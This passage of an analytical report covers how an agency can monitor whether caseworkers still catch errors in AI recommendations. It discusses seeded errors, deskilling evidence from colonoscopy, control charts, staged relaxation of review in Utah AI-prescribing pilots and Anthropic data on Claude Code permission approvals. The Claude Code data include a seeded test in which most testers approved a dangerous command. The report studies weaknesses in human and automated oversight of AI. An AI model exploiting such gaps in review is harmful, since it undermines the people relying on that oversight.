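A short check might contain ten seeded errors among 50 files and take about three hours. It is too small to justify failing anyone, but the agency can use it to decide who needs the full test. If the agency gives the full test to everyone who misses four or more errors, it will test about 1% of caseworkers whose true catch rate is 90%, and 62% of those whose rate has dropped to 60%. More than a third of caseworkers with this serious drop would not be sent for the full test, which is one reason to monitor ordinary work between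 checks.

Aviation also matches retraining to the size of the change. A pilot needs a separate rating for many types of aircraft, but moving to a different variant of the same type may require only some extra training, or just reading about the differences. Pilots also have to stay in practice. Under long-standing US rules, a pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers, and airline captains go back to a simulator or take a check about every six months.

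US nuclear rules have long required both tests and practice. Reactor operators take an operating test every year and a written exam in each requalification cycle, which lasts up to two years. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before they resume their duties.

The agency could copy the practice requirement, for example by having caseworkers decide a few files a week without the AI. The intervals transfer less well, because an airliner's controls stay much the same for years, while a vendor can change a model several times between two annual checks.

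### Whether people lose skill

The best-known evidence that working with AI weakens unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark possible growths. From then on, whether the software was used depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

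The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a drop of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and only four had a higher rate afterwards.

But several other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors had started to hurry. The drop remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Rates also fell most at the centres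 where they had been highest, which would happen to some extent if those rates had been high by luck.

In examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. If lost skill explains the lower rate, the loss must have been large enough to cancel out the software's help. A change that affected every examination, such as different patients or less time for each, would explain the same pattern.

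Two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after the researchers took it away. The interval around this result allows a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible, but a loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI and showed no clear gain or loss afterwards, though some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

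Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured them. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation less convincing. The hospital it studied had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms didn't decline. But the doctors could have improved with experience over that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

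*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) discussed the study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The study's researchers replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses.

The causal evidence is better for short tasks, though it comes from people with much less at stake. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 585 people solved fraction problems, with a randomly chosen group getting help from GPT-5 on the first 11. On three final problems without help, that group solved 71% and the control group 77%. Those who had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use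 the AI, so this last gap may partly reflect existing differences between them.

The session took about 15 minutes, which is hardly long enough to forget how to do fractions, so the people who had AI probably made less effort once it was gone. If the same is true of caseworkers, they would need regular practice at doing the work themselves, not retraining in the entitlement rules. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

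They also argue that losing some unaided skill does no harm if people use the time saved for something more valuable. Caseworkers may no longer need to add up income by hand, but they still need to notice when the AI has added up the wrong income, so the agency should preserve at least that skill.

### Live monitoring

Between tests, the agency can monitor ordinary work in three ways.

The office can place seeded errors in the queue. If each of the 50 caseworkers gets one a week, that adds 50 errors to the about 1,500 wrong recommendations already among the office's 30,000 weekly files. This barely changes how common errors are, so it avoids the prevalence effect. The seeded files should be closed cases with the names changed, and the software must hold the decision so that no letter goes out. It can then tell caseworkers straight away whether they caught the error, which they seldom learn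 in ordinary work.

Seeded cases can only contain errors that the agency already knows about. To find new ones, it can have a second caseworker decide a random sample of files without seeing either the AI's recommendation or the first decision. A sample of 300 files a week would turn up about 15 wrong recommendations. If caseworkers catch 80% of these, they would have accepted three. One week yields too few errors to estimate the catch rate well, but a quarter's results would estimate it to within about six percentage points. At five minutes a file, the reviews would take 25 hours a week.

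The third source is the software's log of overrides and time per file, which costs almost nothing. A caseworker who accepts a refusal after 20 seconds can't have done a five-minute check. Long times are harder to interpret, because the caseworker may have been on the phone. A sensible measure is the share of files that caseworkers accept in less time than it takes to open the attachments.

### What a low override rate means

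Suppose the agency's override rate falls from 5.9% to 2.8% over a year. The vendor says that the model has improved. A claimants' group says that the caseworkers have stopped reading. Either explanation could produce the same figure:

override rate = AI's error rate × catch rate + share of correct outputs × false rejection rate

| | Last year | If the model improved | If attention fell |
|---|---|---|---|
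| AI's error rate | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 2% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted per 6,000 files | 60 | 12 | 180 |
| Seeded errors caught out of 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The agency can use the seeded errors to tell whether caseworkers are still alert, because it knows how many there were. Alert caseworkers will catch about 40 of the 50 however good the model gets, as long as the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as before, while those who have stopped reading will catch about 20.

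Andrikopoulos (2026), in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine*, describes the same problem with written instructions for AI assistants. When an instruction works perfectly, the mistake it prevents never happens, so a manager who counts interventions might delete it as useless. He proposes constructing tasks that provoke the mistake and running them with and without the instruction. He writes from his own practice as an engineer and has not measured how well this works, but the logic is the same as for seeded errors.

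### Control charts

The weekly catch rate on seeded errors will go up and down by chance. A control chart, a standard tool in industrial engineering, shows when a result is too low for chance to be a likely explanation. The usual lower limit is three standard errors below the normal rate:

lower limit = 0.80 − 3 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 50) = 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63

A week with 31 or fewer catches out of 50 triggers an alarm. If the true catch rate stays at 80%, this happens about once in 400 weeks, so the agency will rarely investigate a false alarm.

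However, the chart is poor at detecting moderate falls. If the true rate drops to 70%, the chance of an alarm in any one week is only 14%. There is a 55% chance of no alarm in the first four weeks, and the average wait for one is seven weeks. With 1,500 wrong recommendations a week, a ten-point fall lets through 150 more each week, or about 1,000 over the average wait.

A cumulative chart, known as a CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each week alone. At a catch rate of 80%, the agency expects ten misses a week, and at 70% it expects 15. It can pick a reference value in between, such as 12, and keep a running score:

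new score = old score + misses this week − 12, or zero if the result is negative

The alarm goes off when the score reaches ten. Here are four weeks after the true rate has fallen to 70%:

| Week | Caught out of 50 | Misses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 (72%) | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 35 (70%) | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 37 (74%) | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 33 (66%) | 17 | 11 |

No week comes close to the 63% limit, but the cumulative chart signals in week four. With these settings, it has about the same false alarm rate as the ordinary chart but detects declines sooner. On average, it detects a fall to 70% in four weeks, compared with seven for the ordinary chart, and a fall to 75% in 12 weeks, compared with 35. Okumura and colleagues used cumulative sums to follow their doctors' detection rates over the three years.

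The ordinary chart still detects a sudden collapse slightly faster, so the agency could run both charts and accept more false alarms. It could also seed 200 errors a week instead of 50. The lower limit would then rise to about 72%, and the ordinary chart would detect a fall to 70% in most weeks. This would take nearly 12 hours of caseworkers' time a week instead of three.

An alarm on either chart doesn't show what caused it, so before retesting anyone, the agency should check whether that month's seeded errors were harder than usual, whether many new people had started, and whether the queue was unusually long.

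### Relaxing review in stages

Organisations often want to review a system less as evidence builds that it works. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and reviews those for the next 400 afterwards. From then on, a physician checks a sample of at least 10% once a month. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes this sampling as weekly.

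Suppose the physicians find no errors at all. The highest error rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number reviewed), or roughly 3 ÷ number reviewed

| Patients reviewed without an error | The true error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

After 100 prescriptions without an error, the app could still be wrong for almost three patients in 100. That may be acceptable here, because the pilot covers only eight skin treatments, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. To show an error rate below 1%, the physicians would need 299 patients in a row without an error.

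These limits assume that the physicians notice every error. They see the app's choice when they review it, so automation bias may cause them to miss some. If they catch only 80% of errors, finding no errors in 100 patients supports a limit of 3.7%, and finding none in 500 supports 0.75%. Seeding a few wrong prescriptions would show how closely the physicians are reading. An update to the app would also weaken the earlier evidence.

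The last stage finds problems slowly, and only after patients have the medicine. If the app writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a physician checks 100, a new fault that affects 1% of prescriptions has a 63% chance of appearing in the sample.

Pooled figures can also hide gaps in the evidence. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If each patient renews one drug, the average is 1.3 patients per drug in the first stage and 6.5 across both stages. A clean record would be evidence that the system is usually right about common drugs, but would reveal almost nothing about rare ones. Early results mostly agreed with physicians' judgement, according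 to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but Doctronic's own physicians reviewed them. The state has started an independent review.

If the agency relaxed its checks in the same way, it should tie each stage to a result as well as a number of files. It could require the plausible error rate to be below its limit before moving from reviewing every file in advance to reviewing a sample, and return to the previous stage if the control chart triggers an alarm.

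### How supervision of agents changes with experience

Some of the best data on how operators change over time come from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software. By default, it used to ask the user to approve each action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

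Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of errors caught. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to add missing technical context or make a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who kept using Claude Code for 750 sessions may also have been different to begin with from those who stopped after ten.

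Later figures on approvals are less reassuring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Users seem to read plans more carefully, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate is ambiguous in the same way as the agency's low override rate.

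Anthropic had a research firm run a seeded test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files are at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default, and it doesn't say how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the test. Still, 13.6% is so low that a more realistic test would probably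 also show a serious problem.

Under the new default, an operator who used to approve commands one by one mostly handles actions the automated check has blocked, and has to notice from the agent's work when the check has missed something. A past test of how well they read permission requests is weak evidence of how well they would do either task, so under the agency's rule they would need a full retest.

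### Fairness to staff

Seeded errors can feel like a trap, because the agency deliberately deceives its caseworkers and catches the ones who are tired or overloaded. But it can tell everyone that seeded errors exist, how many there are and what happens with the results, without saying which files contain them. Airport security has long worked this way, showing screeners images of fictional weapons among the real bags. Claimants also have an interest in knowing whether anyone reads their files.

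Privacy is a stronger objection to the logs than to the seeded errors. Time per file shows when someone takes a break, works slowly after an illness or goes to the toilet. The agency can reduce the intrusion by reporting times for teams instead of individuals and deleting the detailed logs after a few weeks. European data protection law already requires the agency to collect no more than it needs. If the agency used an AI to evaluate caseworkers from their logs, that system could itself count as high-risk under the AI Act.

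The results can also be unfair to individuals because each person gets so few seeded errors. An adequate caseworker who catches 80% of errors and gets four seeded errors a month will miss two or more of them in 18% of months. If managers called in everyone who missed two or more, they would call in about nine of 50 such caseworkers every month. Even after a year of weekly seeded errors, one person's catch rate has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

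In an opinion piece for Business Today, a partner at KPMG in India recommends using data on reviewers' interventions to identify who needs more support, training or authority, rather than to punish anyone. This should also make the data more reliable, since reviewers who fear for their jobs can protect their scores by rejecting anything suspicious. Andrikopoulos pairs every measure with a second one that would reveal this kind of gaming. For the agency, the second measure would be the false rejection rate.

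But a caseworker who keeps missing wrong refusals harms claimants, and the agency can't keep offering only support. It could use live results only to decide who takes the full test, and let only that test affect someone's job, since a test with 60 errors is a much fairer way to judge a caseworker. Caseworkers should be able to see their own results and dispute the answer key. If the whole office's catch rate falls, managers should check whether the quota of 120 files is the cause before they look for problems with the staff.
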